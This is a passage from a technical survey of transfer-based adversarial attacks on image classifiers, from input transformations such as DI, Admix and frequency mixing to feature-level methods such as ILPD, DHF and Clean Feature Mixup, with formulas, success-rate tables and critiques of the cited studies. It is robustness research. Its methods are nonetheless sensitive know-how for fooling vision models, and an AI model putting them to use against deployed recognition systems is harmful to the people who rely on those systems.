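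The derivation of TI has a weak step. If a small shift of the image left the loss unchanged, the gradient would shift with the image. Shifting it back would restore the original gradient, so averaging would not blur it. The shortcut works only if the gradient instead stays in place while the image moves. TI is easier to justify as a filter that removes fine detail from the gradient. Dong, Pang and colleagues designed it for defended victims, which rely on different regions of the image from ordinary models. This fits the results in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where TI does worse than DI against every standard victim but better against three of the five defences.

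Lin and colleagues' own transformation, the scale-invariant method or SI, divides the pixel values by powers of two. This darkens the image without changing its size:

g = (1/m) Σ ∇ₓJ(x/2ⁱ, y), for i = 0, 1, …, m − 1

They checked their condition by measuring the average loss of four models on 1,000 images multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 2.0. The loss stayed nearly flat between 0.1 and 1.3. But with their setting of m = 5, the darkest copy is multiplied by 1/16 (0.0625), which is below the smallest factor they tested.

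### Rendered objects, blocks and learned combinations

Later methods change the image far more than a slight resize does.

| Method | What the source model receives |
|---|---|
| ODI (object-based diverse input) | render(x, object, viewpoint, light): a view of a random 3D object, such as a mug, with x printed on it |
| SIA (structure invariant attack) | T_b(x_b) for each block b, so every block gets its own random change |
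| BSR (block shuffle and rotation) | The blocks of x in random order, each rotated by a random angle |
| L2T (learning to transform) | T_K(…T₂(T₁(x))), a chain of changes chosen by a rule that the attack learns as it runs |
| OPS (operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation) | T(x + ξ), for many changes T and many random perturbations ξ |

ODI is inspired by people's ability to recognise a picture printed on a curved surface. It needs a differentiable renderer so that the gradient can pass from the rendered view back to the pixels of x.

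SIA and BSR transform parts of the image separately, whereas a global resize changes the whole image at once. SIA might rotate one block and darken the next, but it leaves the overall layout intact. BSR also breaks up the layout. It is meant to make different models attend to the same regions, since an attack built on a source model that relies on one part of an object may transfer poorly to a victim that relies on another.

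L2T searches for the combination of transformations that works best at each step, rather than using a fixed transformation. OPS, the strongest method of this kind in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, averages over both transformations and random changes to the image. In terms of the bound on the transfer gap, the random changes favour images in flat regions of the loss, while the transformations widen the family of source models.

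### When resizing makes transfer worse

Many attacks now include DI by default. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, found that this is a mistake for sources with adversarial training. They used six versions of ResNet-50, differing only in the largest change each had been trained to withstand, to attack Swin-B, a transformer, with an untargeted momentum attack and a budget of 16/255. Their version of DI shrinks the image slightly and pads it back to full size. The table shows success rates in percent.

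| Source's training budget | Without DI | With DI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

The column without DI is also relevant to the dispute over whether robust models make better sources, because it compares models with the same architecture and training recipe but different strengths of adversarial training. Very mild adversarial training more than doubles the success rate, but nearly all of that gain disappears when the training is strong.

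The DI results depend somewhat on the victim. Against another transformer, ViT-B, DI clearly lowered the success rate only when the source's training budget was 2/255 or higher. In a separate test on four victims, DI lowered one robust source's average success rate by 10.3 points. Its success rate with DI, 65.7%, was still higher than the standard ResNet-50's 58.6%. With the robust source, adding DI to other transformations also lowered success rates on Swin-B, from 46.1% to 40.4% for SIA and from 41.2% to 36.1% for BSR.

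Jiang and Chen suggest that the difference comes from how noisy the source's gradient is. When they added random noise of at most 1/255 to each pixel value, the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after was about 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.98 for a robust one. Averaging gradients over resized images cancels noise, but resizing also makes the gradient less like that of the original image. A standard source gains more from the noise reduction than it loses from this change, while a robust source has little noise to cancel. They present this as a candidate explanation because the simplified model behind it fits the measured gradients poorly.

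The effect was smaller on CIFAR-10 and nearly vanished on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. All the robust sources had trained against changes with a limit on how much each pixel value could change, so the result may not apply to Byun and colleagues' robust source, whose training limited the Euclidean length of the change. Even so, anyone who tests a defence with a robust source should also run the attack without DI, because DI may make the defence look stronger than it is.

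### Admix and ordinary mixup

All the transformations so far use only the image under attack. Mixup, a technique for training classifiers, blends two images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′,  ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)y′

Here x′ is a second image with label y′, and λ lies between 0 and 1. In *Admix*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) first tried mixup unchanged in a momentum attack on Inception-v3. The success rate fell from 100% to 71.8% on the source model and changed by −1.3 to +3.3 percentage points on the six victim models.

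They gave two reasons for this poor result. The second image can take up as much of the blend as the first, so the gradient may have little to do with the image under attack. The blended label also adds (1 − λ)J(x̃, y′) to the loss. An untargeted attack raises the loss, so this term pushes the image away from class y′, even though the attack would succeed if the model classified the image as y′.

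Admix therefore adds only a small amount of the second image, which comes from another class, and keeps the original label:

x̃ = γ(x + ηx′),  with label y

The weight η is 0.2, so the added image has one sixth of the total weight in the sum. A pixel value of 100 combined with one of 200 gives 140. The factor γ takes the same values as in SI, from 1 down to 1/16, and with γ = ½ the 140 becomes 70. At each step the attack draws three added images, uses five values of γ for each, and averages the 15 gradients.

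Admix reduces to SI when η = 0, so SI is the natural comparison. With Inception-v3 as the source model, both methods fooled it every time. Admix raised the average success rate over six victims from about 47% to 56%, and the rate on Inception-v4 from 69.4% to 82.6%. Admix uses three times as many gradients per step as SI, which could explain part of the gain.

A test with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another, suggests that the extra gradients are not the whole explanation. Wang, He and colleagues ran CutMix with the same procedure as Admix. It did better than SI on standard victim models but worse on adversarially trained ones, and much worse than Admix on both.

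Admix changes mixup in two ways, which were also tested separately. Keeping the original label improved ordinary mixup, and making the original image dominant improved it more, even with blended labels. Using both changes together worked best.

### Do images transfer better near several decision boundaries?

A decision boundary is the set of images for which a model's two highest class scores are equal. Wang, He and colleagues suggested that adding part of another image, as Admix does, moves x̃ closer to such a boundary, where the gradient is a better guide. As evidence, they noted that CutMix, which does not necessarily move the image closer to a boundary, did worse than Admix. This evidence is weak because the two methods differ in many other ways.

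Wang and Yin (2023) claim in *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability* that adversarial images transfer better when they lie where the boundaries of several wrong classes meet. They assume that well-trained models have similar boundaries.

An invented example with three classes shows why this might work. Class A is correct, and the source gives one adversarial image scores of 4 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C. If a victim scores B three points lower, A wins and the attack fails. The source gives a second image scores of 4, 6 and 6, which puts it on the boundary between B and C. The same victim gives it 4, 3 and 6, so C wins and the attack succeeds. To classify the second image correctly, a victim has to score both wrong classes lower than the source does.

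An adversarial image needs to be near the boundary between the two wrong classes but well away from the region of the correct one. At the exact point where all three classes meet, their scores are equal, so a small difference in the victim model can bring back the correct answer.

The direct evidence comes from a toy problem in which Wang and Yin trained two linear models on two-dimensional points from three classes and attacked points from the first class. Admix moved the points closer to where the other two classes meet than the plain momentum attack did. Points near there fooled both models, while a point that crossed the first model's boundary elsewhere fooled only that model. The toy problem has just three regions with straight borders, whereas an ImageNet classifier has far more classes and inputs, and its boundaries are curved. Wang and Yin did not measure where adversarial images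 lie relative to those boundaries.

Their ImageNet evidence is indirect. They argued that Admix's small weight stops it from moving images far enough towards the meeting of boundaries, and designed a method called MIST without that limit. MIST mixes two images with λ drawn between 0.2 and 0.8. To keep the second label from interfering, it computes a separate gradient for each image:

gradient for x₁: ∇J(x̃, y₁) · λ,  gradient for x₂: ∇J(x̃, y₂) · (1 − λ)

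Each mixed image thus supplies a gradient for attacking both originals. MIST also shifts the second image at random before mixing. The table gives success rates for adversarial images computed on ResNet-18, averaged from the reported results for seven victim models. The Admix version leaves out the scaled copies.

| Attack | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Momentum only | 48.4 |
| Admix without scaling | 56.3 |
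| MIST without the shift | 71.8 |
| MIST | 83.4 |

Heavier mixing helps a lot here, as the claim predicts, but any change that makes the inputs more varied would also help. Two details favour variety as the explanation. The random shift adds almost 12 points without adding any more of the other class. Wang and Yin also found that fixing λ at 0.5 worked worst of the ranges they tried, although it should work best if the aim were to give both classes equal weight. Without the shift, the fixed value gave 91.8% on convolutional victims and 47.2% on transformers, compared with 95.4% and 54.2% for λ between 0.2 and 0.8. They attribute the drop to reduced diversity.

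These results also seem to conflict with the original Admix tests, where equal mixing with the original label did worse than Admix. The two comparisons use different source models, and Admix used its scaled copies in the earlier one. MIST also averages over up to 30 mixed images, which may cancel the errors that heavy mixing introduces. How much of another image an attacker should add therefore depends on how many gradients the attacker can compute. The boundary account remains plausible but has little direct support on real images.

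### Mixing frequencies

A Fourier transform F rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and gradual changes of colour, while high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed-Frequency Inputs*, used this to criticise Admix. Because the transform is linear, it splits an Admix image into four parts:

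F(x + ηx′) = F_low(x) + F_high(x) + ηF_low(x′) + ηF_high(x′)

The original image's high frequencies, F_high(x), remain at full strength. Qian and colleagues argue that classifiers rely heavily on these fine details, and that an attack that always sees them with the same label will overfit to the source's response to them. Their method, mixed-frequency inputs or MFI, replaces them. The hard version swaps in the high frequencies of another image and adds random noise ξ:

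T(x) = F⁻¹(F_low(x) + F_high(x′)) + ξ

The soft version uses (1 − λ)F_high(x) + λF_high(x′), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1, because a complete swap might confuse the classifier. Both versions then make scaled copies, as Admix does.

With Inception-v3 as the source and a ResNet-50 as the victim, the hard version of MFI succeeded 80.7% of the time and the soft version 82.4%, compared with 40.3% for the momentum attack. Both versions also beat Admix on all the standard convolutional victims. Qian and colleagues calculate the success rate by dividing the number of images that fool the victim by the number that fool the source. This raises MFI's scores slightly relative to some rivals, because MFI fails on the source more often than they do.

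Qian and colleagues replace ηF_low(x′) with added noise, arguing that the noise's energy is concentrated at low frequencies. But independent noise on each pixel has the same expected energy at every frequency, so it disturbs fine detail too. Part of MFI's advantage may therefore come from the noise rather than from the other image.

### SAFER mixes before the attack begins

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) mix images for another purpose in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*. Their method, SAFER, uses two operations. BlockMix cuts the clean image into a 5 by 5 grid and replaces each block, with a probability of 10%, by the matching block from an image of another class. Self-Mix then converts the result into frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, rotates a copy of that spectrum by up to 45 degrees, and adds the copy back at 0.4 strength.

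SAFER mixes the clean image 30 times, all before the first attack step. For each mixed version, it computes how strongly every feature in one chosen layer affects the classification, then averages these values into fixed weights Δ. The attack then runs for ten steps with a new objective, reducing Σ Δ · f_k(x), where f_k(x) are the features of the current adversarial image in that layer. The mixed images determine which features to attack, but the attack steps compute gradients only on the current adversarial image, so SAFER is not an input transformation in the sense of DI or Admix.

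In the published algorithm, the weights are derivatives of the loss, which would have the wrong sign if the loss is cross-entropy. SAFER takes the approach from FIA (feature importance-aware attack), an earlier method that uses the logit of the true class.

Luo and colleagues tested the two operations separately on Inception-v3. The table shows averages calculated from their results on seven victims. The last row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper. It shows FIA, which uses the same kind of objective but computes the weights from images with randomly masked pixels.

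| Images used to compute the weights | Success on source (%) | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain momentum attack) | 100.0 | 27.0 |
| BlockMix | 96.2 | 48.6 |
| Self-Mix | 96.0 | 60.8 |
| BlockMix and Self-Mix | 98.5 | 66.1 |
| Random pixel masks (FIA) | 98.3 | 59.7 |

The first row lacks both mixing and the feature objective, so the 39-point gap between it and the full method does not measure the effect of mixing alone. FIA is a fairer baseline. The full method beats it by about 6 points and Self-Mix alone by about 1, while BlockMix alone falls 11 points below it. Luo and colleagues conclude that an attack should disturb both an image's content and its texture. The results do show that the two operations work better together, but most of SAFER's advantage over the momentum attack comes from attacking features rather than from mixing.

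### Why pixel mixing has a limited reach

Every method in this section applies its random change to the pixels, so the change affects a deeper layer only to the extent that the earlier layers preserve it. The attacker cannot control how much the change affects any particular layer.

Mixing pixels is also different from mixing features. Suppose that a filter in the first layer, before ReLU, gives +3 for the original image and −20 for the added one. Ignoring its bias, the filter is linear, so an Admix image with η = 0.2 gives 3 − 4 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. If the attacker applied ReLU to the two filter outputs before mixing them, the result would be 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 3. Mixing the pixels therefore erases a feature of the original image that mixing after ReLU would preserve. A deep network repeats this kind of step dozens of times, which makes the effect of a given η on a late layer hard to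 predict. To disturb a late layer more, an attacker has to mix more heavily at the input, and beyond some point the source model no longer recognises the original image in the mixture.

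## Mixing an image's own clean features back in

Several attacks change the computation at a chosen layer of the source model instead of changing its input. They assume that networks trained on similar photographs compute similar intermediate features, such as edges and textures, even if the networks combine those features differently to reach a final decision. If so, a change that disturbs the shared features should transfer better than one that exploits only the source's last layers.

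Huang, Katsman and colleagues also argue, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, that the perturbation budget limits changes to the pixels but not to the features. Two images within the same budget can shift a layer's features by very different amounts, so the attacker can look for one that shifts them far in a harmful direction.

### Attacks on features that do not mix them

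The source model is f(x) = g(h(x)), where h denotes the layers up to the chosen one and g denotes the layers after it. The clean image is x, the perturbation so far is δ, and the current features are h(x + δ).

Huang and colleagues' intermediate level attack (ILA) has two stages. First, an ordinary attack runs for ten steps and produces an image x′, which gives a direction in feature space, v = h(x′) − h(x). The attack then restarts from the clean image and spends ten steps maximising v · (h(x + δ) − h(x)), which is large when the features move far in roughly the direction of v. With a ResNet-18 source on CIFAR-10, ILA cut the accuracy of DenseNet-121 to 30.4%, compared with 35.1% for 20 steps of the momentum attack.

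FIA, the attack that SAFER builds on, also replaces the loss. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, argue that pushing all features away from their clean values wastes effort on those that matter only to the source model. Like SAFER, FIA therefore weights features by their influence on the classification, which it measures using randomly masked copies of the image. With Inception-v3 as the source, FIA's success rate averaged 74.0% over six victims, compared with 36.7% for the momentum attack and 43.9% for NRDM, which enlarges the shift in features without weighting it.

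Attacks of this type depend heavily on the choice of layer. When Luo and colleagues tried SAFER at a series of layers in Inception-v3, success rose with depth up to a layer near the middle of the network, then fell sharply. This is probably because early features are too far from the decision to affect it much and late features are too specific to the source model.

FAUG, from *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), keeps the ordinary loss and adds normally distributed noise to the features output by one layer at every step. With a ResNet-50 source and noise after the first convolution, it raised the momentum attack's transfer rate across seven victim models from 55.6% to 61.6%. Uniform noise worked almost as well, but the choice of layer mattered a great deal. Noise after the max-pooling layer, shortly after the first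 convolution, gave 46.6%, worse than no noise.

Feature mixing also keeps the ordinary loss, but it replaces part of the current features with clean ones. The table compares the methods.

| Method | What the upper layers g receive | What the attack optimises |
|---|---|---|
| ILA | Not used in the second stage | Movement of the features along v |
| FIA | Not used after the weights are set | Weighted sum of the features |
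| FAUG | h(x + δ) + noise | Ordinary loss |
| ILPD (intermediate-level perturbation decay) | A fixed mixture of h(x + δ) and h(x) | Ordinary loss |
| DHF (diversifying the high-level features) | A random mixture at many layers, with some features replaced by their mean | Ordinary loss |

ILPD and DHF share the same basic operation, but published categories can obscure this. In their benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues list ILPD with ILA and FIA as an attack with an advanced objective function, and DHF with FAUG as an attack that modifies the model.

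### How ILPD works

Li and colleagues designed ILPD to correct a fault in ILA. ILA's objective increases with the size of the change in features as well as its alignment with v, so the features drift away from v. In a test with VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between v and the final change in features was about 0.90. The victim in this test had the same lower layers as the source, so both models computed the same features for any image. Even this slight drift weakened the attack enough that ILA's change in features raised the victim's loss less than smaller changes exactly along v did.

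The obvious remedy is to take a harmful direction v and multiply it by some factor γ greater than 1. The difficulty is that no image within the perturbation budget may produce features as extreme as h(x) + γv. Li and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from an image that does exist. Its change in features is Δ = h(x + δ) − h(x). They treat the smaller change Δ/γ as the guide and choose δ so that this guide alone causes a high loss:

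maximise J(g(h(x) + Δ/γ), y)

Writing out Δ gives the mixture:

h(x) + (1/γ)(h(x + δ) − h(x)) = (1/γ)h(x + δ) + (1 − 1/γ)h(x)

This is feature mixing with a fixed mixing ratio of 1 − 1/γ. The clean features come from the image under attack and are mixed in at one layer in every pass. Mixing stops when the attack ends, so the finished image produces the full Δ in the source model. This Δ is γ times the change that the upper layers received during the attack and points in the same direction.

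In an invented example, a feature has a clean value of 2, and the source misclassifies the image once the upper layers receive a value above 5. The attack has raised the feature to 6. With 1/γ = 0.5, the upper layers receive 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, so the source still classifies the image correctly. The attack has to raise the feature above 8 to bring the mixed value above 5.

| 1/γ | Value that g receives when the feature is 6 | Feature value needed for g to receive 5 |
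|---|---|---|
| 1 (no mixing) | 6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 32 |

If a victim model errs only when the feature exceeds 7, an image that raises the feature to 6 would not fool it, but one that raises it past 8 would. The last row shows the risk of going too far, since it may be impossible to reach 32 within the perturbation budget.

This arithmetic makes the method look more powerful than it is, because an ordinary attack does not stop when the source first errs. Both attacks keep going for a set number of steps under the same budget. They differ in the direction of those steps. By the chain rule, ILPD's gradient is

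(1/γ) · ∇ₓh(x + δ) · ∇J(g(z), y), where z is the mixture and the last gradient is with respect to z

The sign step discards the factor 1/γ, so ILPD differs from I-FGSM only by calculating the upper layers' gradient at the mixed features instead of the current ones. If g were linear and the attack used the logit loss, that gradient would be the same everywhere and mixing would change nothing. ILPD therefore works only because the upper layers and the softmax are nonlinear.

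Setting 1/γ to 1 gives the ordinary attack. As 1/γ approaches 0, the upper layers' gradient approaches the clean image's gradient, which Li and colleagues show is roughly the direction ILA uses. ILPD lies between these two extremes.

### Evidence for ILPD

In a direct comparison, ILPD changed the features less than ILA did but raised the victim's loss more, to 4.54 compared with 4.08. This supports the concern about drift. It also means that ILPD's advantage does not come from changing the features as much as possible, although its derivation might suggest otherwise.

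Li and colleagues tested values of 1/γ from 0.1 to 1 in untargeted attacks. Every value below 1 beat the ordinary attack on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The best value was 0.1 for a ResNet-50 source on ImageNet and 0.3 for a VGG-19 source on CIFAR-10. They recommend values between 0.1 and 0.5, which means that between half and nine tenths of the mixture comes from the clean image. They did not test values below 0.1 on ImageNet, so the optimum there may be lower. They also tested these values on the same victim models as in their main comparison, which may make the tuned results look slightly better than they are.

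The choice of layer matters less than it does for attacks with a feature loss. On ResNet-50, Li and colleagues mixed at the end of the second of four stages and averaged 57.1% over 13 ImageNet victims. Each of the first eleven positions they tried gave more than 53%, including the first, at 53.1%.

That last figure casts some doubt on the idea that shared intermediate features explain the gain. A convolution is linear, so mixing its outputs is the same as mixing its inputs. Mixing right after the first convolution therefore amounts to calculating the gradient on x + δ/γ, an image with only a fraction of the perturbation. Most of ILPD's advantage seems to come from weakening the perturbation, with a further four points from mixing at a well-chosen layer.

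In the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 comparisons, Li and colleagues also added fresh noise to the clean image at every step. Some rival methods apply random changes to that image, and the noise was meant to make the comparison fair. It had a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255, which is larger than the attack's ImageNet budget of 8. The clean features in the mixture therefore varied from step to step. I-FGSM, which averaged 22.4% on the same victims, had no such noise, so comparing it with the mixing attack does not isolate the effect of mixing.

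Li and colleagues argue that ILPD works by weakening the feedback loop that drives the source's and victim's gradients apart. Mixing in clean features makes the source's prediction less wrong during the attack, so it should stay closer to the victim's prediction.

They checked this on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks. ILPD kept the two networks' gradients more similar than I-FGSM did, especially after the first 20 steps. The networks' predictions and the sets of features above zero also matched better. After 100 steps, ILPD's success rate on the victims was 4.0 percentage points higher. The measurements fit the explanation, but the gain is modest and all the networks had the same design, so it is unclear whether better alignment also explains the much larger gains on other architectures.

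### Diversifying the high-level features

ILPD mixes heavily at one layer, whereas DHF mixes lightly at many. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability*. At each of the chosen layers, DHF replaces the current features with

(1 − α) · current features + α · clean features, with α drawn at random between 0 and 0.2

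Here α is the mixing ratio, not a step size. DHF also picks 10% of the layer's features at random and replaces each with the mean of the features. It applies both operations to the last five sixths of the layers and uses the ordinary loss.

The small ratio can have a large effect because the mixing is repeated at many layers. In a simplified linear network without skip connections, a layer that takes 10% of its output from the clean image removes 10% of the perturbation that reaches it. After 20 such layers, about 12% (0.9²⁰) of the perturbation is left, which is close to ILPD's strongest setting. The effect is probably weaker in a ResNet, where skip connections carry features past some layers unchanged.

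Wang, Zhang and colleagues justify DHF by arguing that large networks have more parameters than they need and should therefore tolerate small changes to their features, particularly in later layers. They think the features that survive such changes are the ones that different models share. To test this tolerance, they masked random features in ResNet-101. Masking 10% of the features in the last sixth of the layers hardly affected accuracy, and masking half left it at 60.0%.

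They support this with a lemma from research on quantisation, which compresses a network by rounding its weights. According to the lemma, the same change to the weights raises the loss less in a layer where the loss has lower average curvature, and later layers tend to have lower curvature. But the lemma is about weights, and they extend it to features without a separate proof. The masking test is more direct, but it shows only that one model can do without some of its features, not that other models share the remaining ones.

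Their results also only partly support the focus on high-level features. Transfer kept improving as DHF covered more layers, up to five sixths of the network, and fell only when DHF covered all of them. This is better evidence for leaving out the earliest layers than for concentrating on the late ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues computed untargeted adversarial images on three source models and tested them on nine networks, leaving out the source each time. The table gives averages over the nine networks, calculated from their results. Ghost networks, an earlier method, randomly drop or rescale features throughout the source model.

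| Version of the momentum attack | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified source | 45.2 |
| Ghost networks | 57.7 |
| DHF | 61.1 |

On eight defences, where all the attacks also used random resizing, DHF averaged 56.2%, the unmodified source 43.1% and ghost networks only 33.5%.

Mixing seems to contribute more to transfer than random replacement does. Raising the upper limit on α from 0 to 0.2 steadily improved transfer, and higher limits reduced it. Raising the share of replaced features from 0 to 10% improved transfer only slightly, and larger shares reduced it considerably.

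The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues gives reason to doubt that mixing helps because the features are clean. From a ResNet-50 source, the transfer rates calculated from its results are 33.1% for the momentum attack, 45.2% for DHF, which mixes in clean features at many layers, and 45.4% for FAUG, which uses random noise at one layer. DHF's gain could therefore come largely from making the gradients more varied, as noise does, rather than from the clean features themselves. However, ILPD reached about 60% in the same benchmark, well above FAUG.

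### Why ILPD fails in targeted attacks

Li and colleagues tested ILPD only in untargeted attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues also ran it as a targeted attack for 300 steps, and its average success rate was 1.6%. Even that average is inflated by the source model, which the table lists separately from the twelve other models and defences.

| Targeted attack | Success on source, ResNet-50 (%) | Transfer rate (%) |
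|---|---|---|
| ILPD | 14.2 | 0.6 |
| BFA, a refinement of FIA | 24.8 | 2.5 |
| Logit loss | 57.2 | 11.2 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 99.1 | 32.4 |

As an untargeted attack, ILPD fooled the same source model 97.9% of the time. Its targeted version transfers poorly because it usually fails to produce the target class even on the source model, which it can fully access, not because it overfits to that model.

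One possible cause is that the clean features suppress the attack too strongly. They all favour the true class, and at 1/γ = 0.1 they make up nine tenths of the mixture. An untargeted attack only has to weaken the evidence for that class, but a targeted attack has to build up evidence for another class with the remaining tenth, and the perturbation budget may be too small for that.

The attack could also overshoot. Suppose the source assigns the mixed features to the target class when they contain one tenth of the perturbation's effect. The finished image has the full effect, so its features are ten times as far from the clean features in the same direction. At that distance, they may have passed through the target class's region and into that of a third class. A targeted attack would then fail, although an untargeted one would still succeed. ILPD uses the same ratio at every step, so the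 source never receives the full perturbation during the attack and the overshoot goes uncorrected.

These two failures would look different inside the source model. After an overshoot, the model would assign the mixed features, but not the finished image, to the target class. If the clean features were too strong, it would assign neither to that class. The benchmark reports results only for finished images, so its results cannot distinguish the two failures.

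The settings may also explain the 1.6%, which is a result for one configuration. ILPD is identical to the ordinary attack at 1/γ = 1, so with values close to 1 it should succeed on the source about as often. The values that Li and colleagues recommend suit untargeted attacks.

The benchmark may also be part of the problem. The logit loss, which involves no feature mixing, reached the target class on only 57.2% of images when tested on its own source model. Zhao and colleagues had reached 72.5% with that loss on a victim model, also using a ResNet-50 source and 300 steps. The newer test seems to make some targeted attacks harder, perhaps because of its ResNet-50's weights or the way it runs the attacks. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Clean Feature Mixup, which mixes features at randomly chosen layers, reached 99.1% on the same source.

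Mixing an image's own clean features back in does not by itself make a targeted attack fail. The most direct evidence comes from Byun and colleagues, who ran Clean Feature Mixup using only the image's own features and none from other images. Its targeted success rate still averaged about 56% over ten difficult victim models, compared with 61.9% for the full method and 37.0% for Admix.

That version mixes differently from ILPD. It leaves most layers unmixed in any one pass and draws the mixing ratio at random between 0 and 0.75, so the upper layers receive the perturbation at many strengths. This should protect it from both overshooting and excessive restraint. However, Byun and colleagues also used a mildly adversarially trained source, the logit loss and random resizing, all of which can help targeted attacks. Given the contrast, ILPD's fixed, heavy mixing is the most likely problem, but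 no experiment has yet varied the mixing while holding the source, loss and resizing constant.

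## Clean Feature Mixup

Byun and colleagues presented Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) at CVPR 2023 as a method for targeted attacks. CFM mixes an image with the clean features of other images as well as its own, whereas ILPD and DHF use only the image's own. It randomly chooses which layers to mix, which image to mix in and how strongly to mix it.

### One run of the attack

The attacker works on a batch of images, each with its own target class. Byun and colleagues use batches of 20. They attach a small module to each eligible layer of the source model without changing the model's weights.

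The attacker first passes the unaltered images through the source model once, without computing gradients. Each module stores its layer's output for every image in the batch.

Every later pass is an attack step. The attacker first resizes the images at random with RDI and then passes them through the source. At each module, the following happens:

- With probability p, the module mixes features in this pass. Otherwise the layer's output continues unchanged.
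- If it mixes, it shuffles the batch to pair each image with the stored features of one image, which may be the same image.
- It draws a separate mixing ratio for every channel, anywhere between 0 and an upper limit α_max.

The mixed features of image i are

f′ᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) ⊙ fᵢ + αᵢ ⊙ cⱼ

Here fᵢ stands for the current features of image i, and cⱼ for the clean features of image j, which the shuffle paired with image i. The vector αᵢ contains one mixing ratio per channel, and ⊙ multiplies every value in a channel by that channel's ratio.

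The next layer receives f′ᵢ. After the forward pass, the attacker computes the logit loss for the target class and its gradient with respect to the pixels. The update is the usual one, with momentum, the blur from TI and a clipped step of 2/255.

On ImageNet, Byun and colleagues set p to 0.1 and α_max to 0.75, so the average ratio is 0.375. On CIFAR-10 they raise p to 0.25. They count the pass that stores the clean features as one of the usual 300 steps, which leaves 299 for the attack. An attacker could keep all 300 by skipping the resizing in the first attack step, so that the same pass also stores the clean features.

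For example, one channel at one position in the grid might have the value 4 for the image under attack, 1 for the same image before the attack and −2 for another image in the batch. The table shows the mixed value for three ratios.

| Mixed in | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own clean value, 1 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Another image's clean value, −2 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The attack had raised this value by 3. At a ratio of 0.5, mixing in the image's own clean value cancels half of that rise, while mixing in the other image's value cancels all of it.

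The modules store features from before the ReLU, because ReLU sets negative values to 0. If they stored features from after it, the other image's −2 would become 0, and the mixed value at a ratio of 0.5 would be 2 instead of 1. An image that barely lacks a pattern would also have the same stored value as one that strongly lacks it.

Each module mixes independently with a fixed probability, so the number of mixed layers varies between passes. In a source model with 50 eligible layers, about five mix in an average pass. Three to seven mix in roughly three quarters of passes, and none mix in about one pass in 200. Byun and colleagues say that mixing in every layer would disrupt the model too much. They add that a fixed probability makes the method easier to apply to networks of different depths, since it disturbs about the same share of layers in each.

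### Why the shallow layers stay unmixed

A convolutional layer is eligible only if its output grid is at most one sixteenth the size of the input image. Networks typically reach that size after two pooling layers that each halve the height and width.

Byun and colleagues leave out earlier layers because their features vary too much with the input transformation. The stored features come from the original image, while RDI has resized and moved the current one. If RDI puts a 299-pixel image in the corner of a 340-pixel square and shrinks the square to 299 pixels, parts of the picture move by up to 36 pixels. That is a shift of up to 18 grid cells in the first layer of ResNet-50, where a cell is two pixels wide, but only about one cell in the last convolutional layers, where a cell is 32 pixels wide. Mixing in an early layer would therefore combine features from quite different parts of the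 picture.

CFM also attaches its modules to all fully connected layers, including the last one, which outputs the logits. With the logit loss, mixing at that last layer has no effect on the attack, because it multiplies the whole gradient by the target class's value of 1 − α, and the momentum method rescales every gradient anyway. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, so CFM affects it only through the convolutional layers.

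Within those layers, CFM changes the gradient in two ways. Like ILPD, it calculates the upper layers' gradient at mixed features instead of the current ones. It also multiplies the gradient flowing back through each channel by that channel's 1 − α, which lies between 0.25 and 1. Because these factors differ between channels, they can change which pixels the attack raises and which it lowers. ILPD multiplies every channel by the same factor, which the sign step discards.

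### The competition argument

Byun and colleagues designed CFM to imitate competition between perturbations. They suggest that an ordinary attack may find a few useful features early and keep pushing them, even though a victim model may be insensitive to those features. To prevent this, the attacker could compute each adversarial image alongside opposing perturbations, some pushing it back towards its true class and others towards different wrong classes. Optimising those perturbations would require extra gradients at every step, so CFM uses stored clean features in their place.

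The argument rests on four premises:

1. An image's own clean features pull the source's prediction back towards the true class.
2. Another image's clean features pull the prediction towards that image's class.
3. To reach the target class despite these pulls, the attack has to use more features.
4. An adversarial image that uses more features transfers better, because a victim model is less likely to be insensitive to all of them.

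The pulls towards other classes are plausible, since the source's later layers infer the class from these features, but they are not guaranteed in every pass. In *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) express the requirement as an inequality, in which the attack's loss must be higher with mixing than without it. They object that clean features are not optimised to satisfy this inequality. In the example above, mixing in an image with a value of 6 instead of −2 would have raised the value from 4 to 5, which would have helped the attack if that channel supports the target class.

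The weakest step in the argument is the claim that opposition from clean features leads the attack to use more features. With the logit loss, the attack raises the average target logit over many random passes, without having to reach the target class in each one. Suppose the layers above the mixing point are linear and an attack can raise the target logit by 10 either by changing one channel by 10 or by changing five channels by 2 each. The average mixing ratio is 0.375, so an average of 6.25 of that rise would remain after one round of mixing in both cases, and mixing would not favor changing five channels over changing one.

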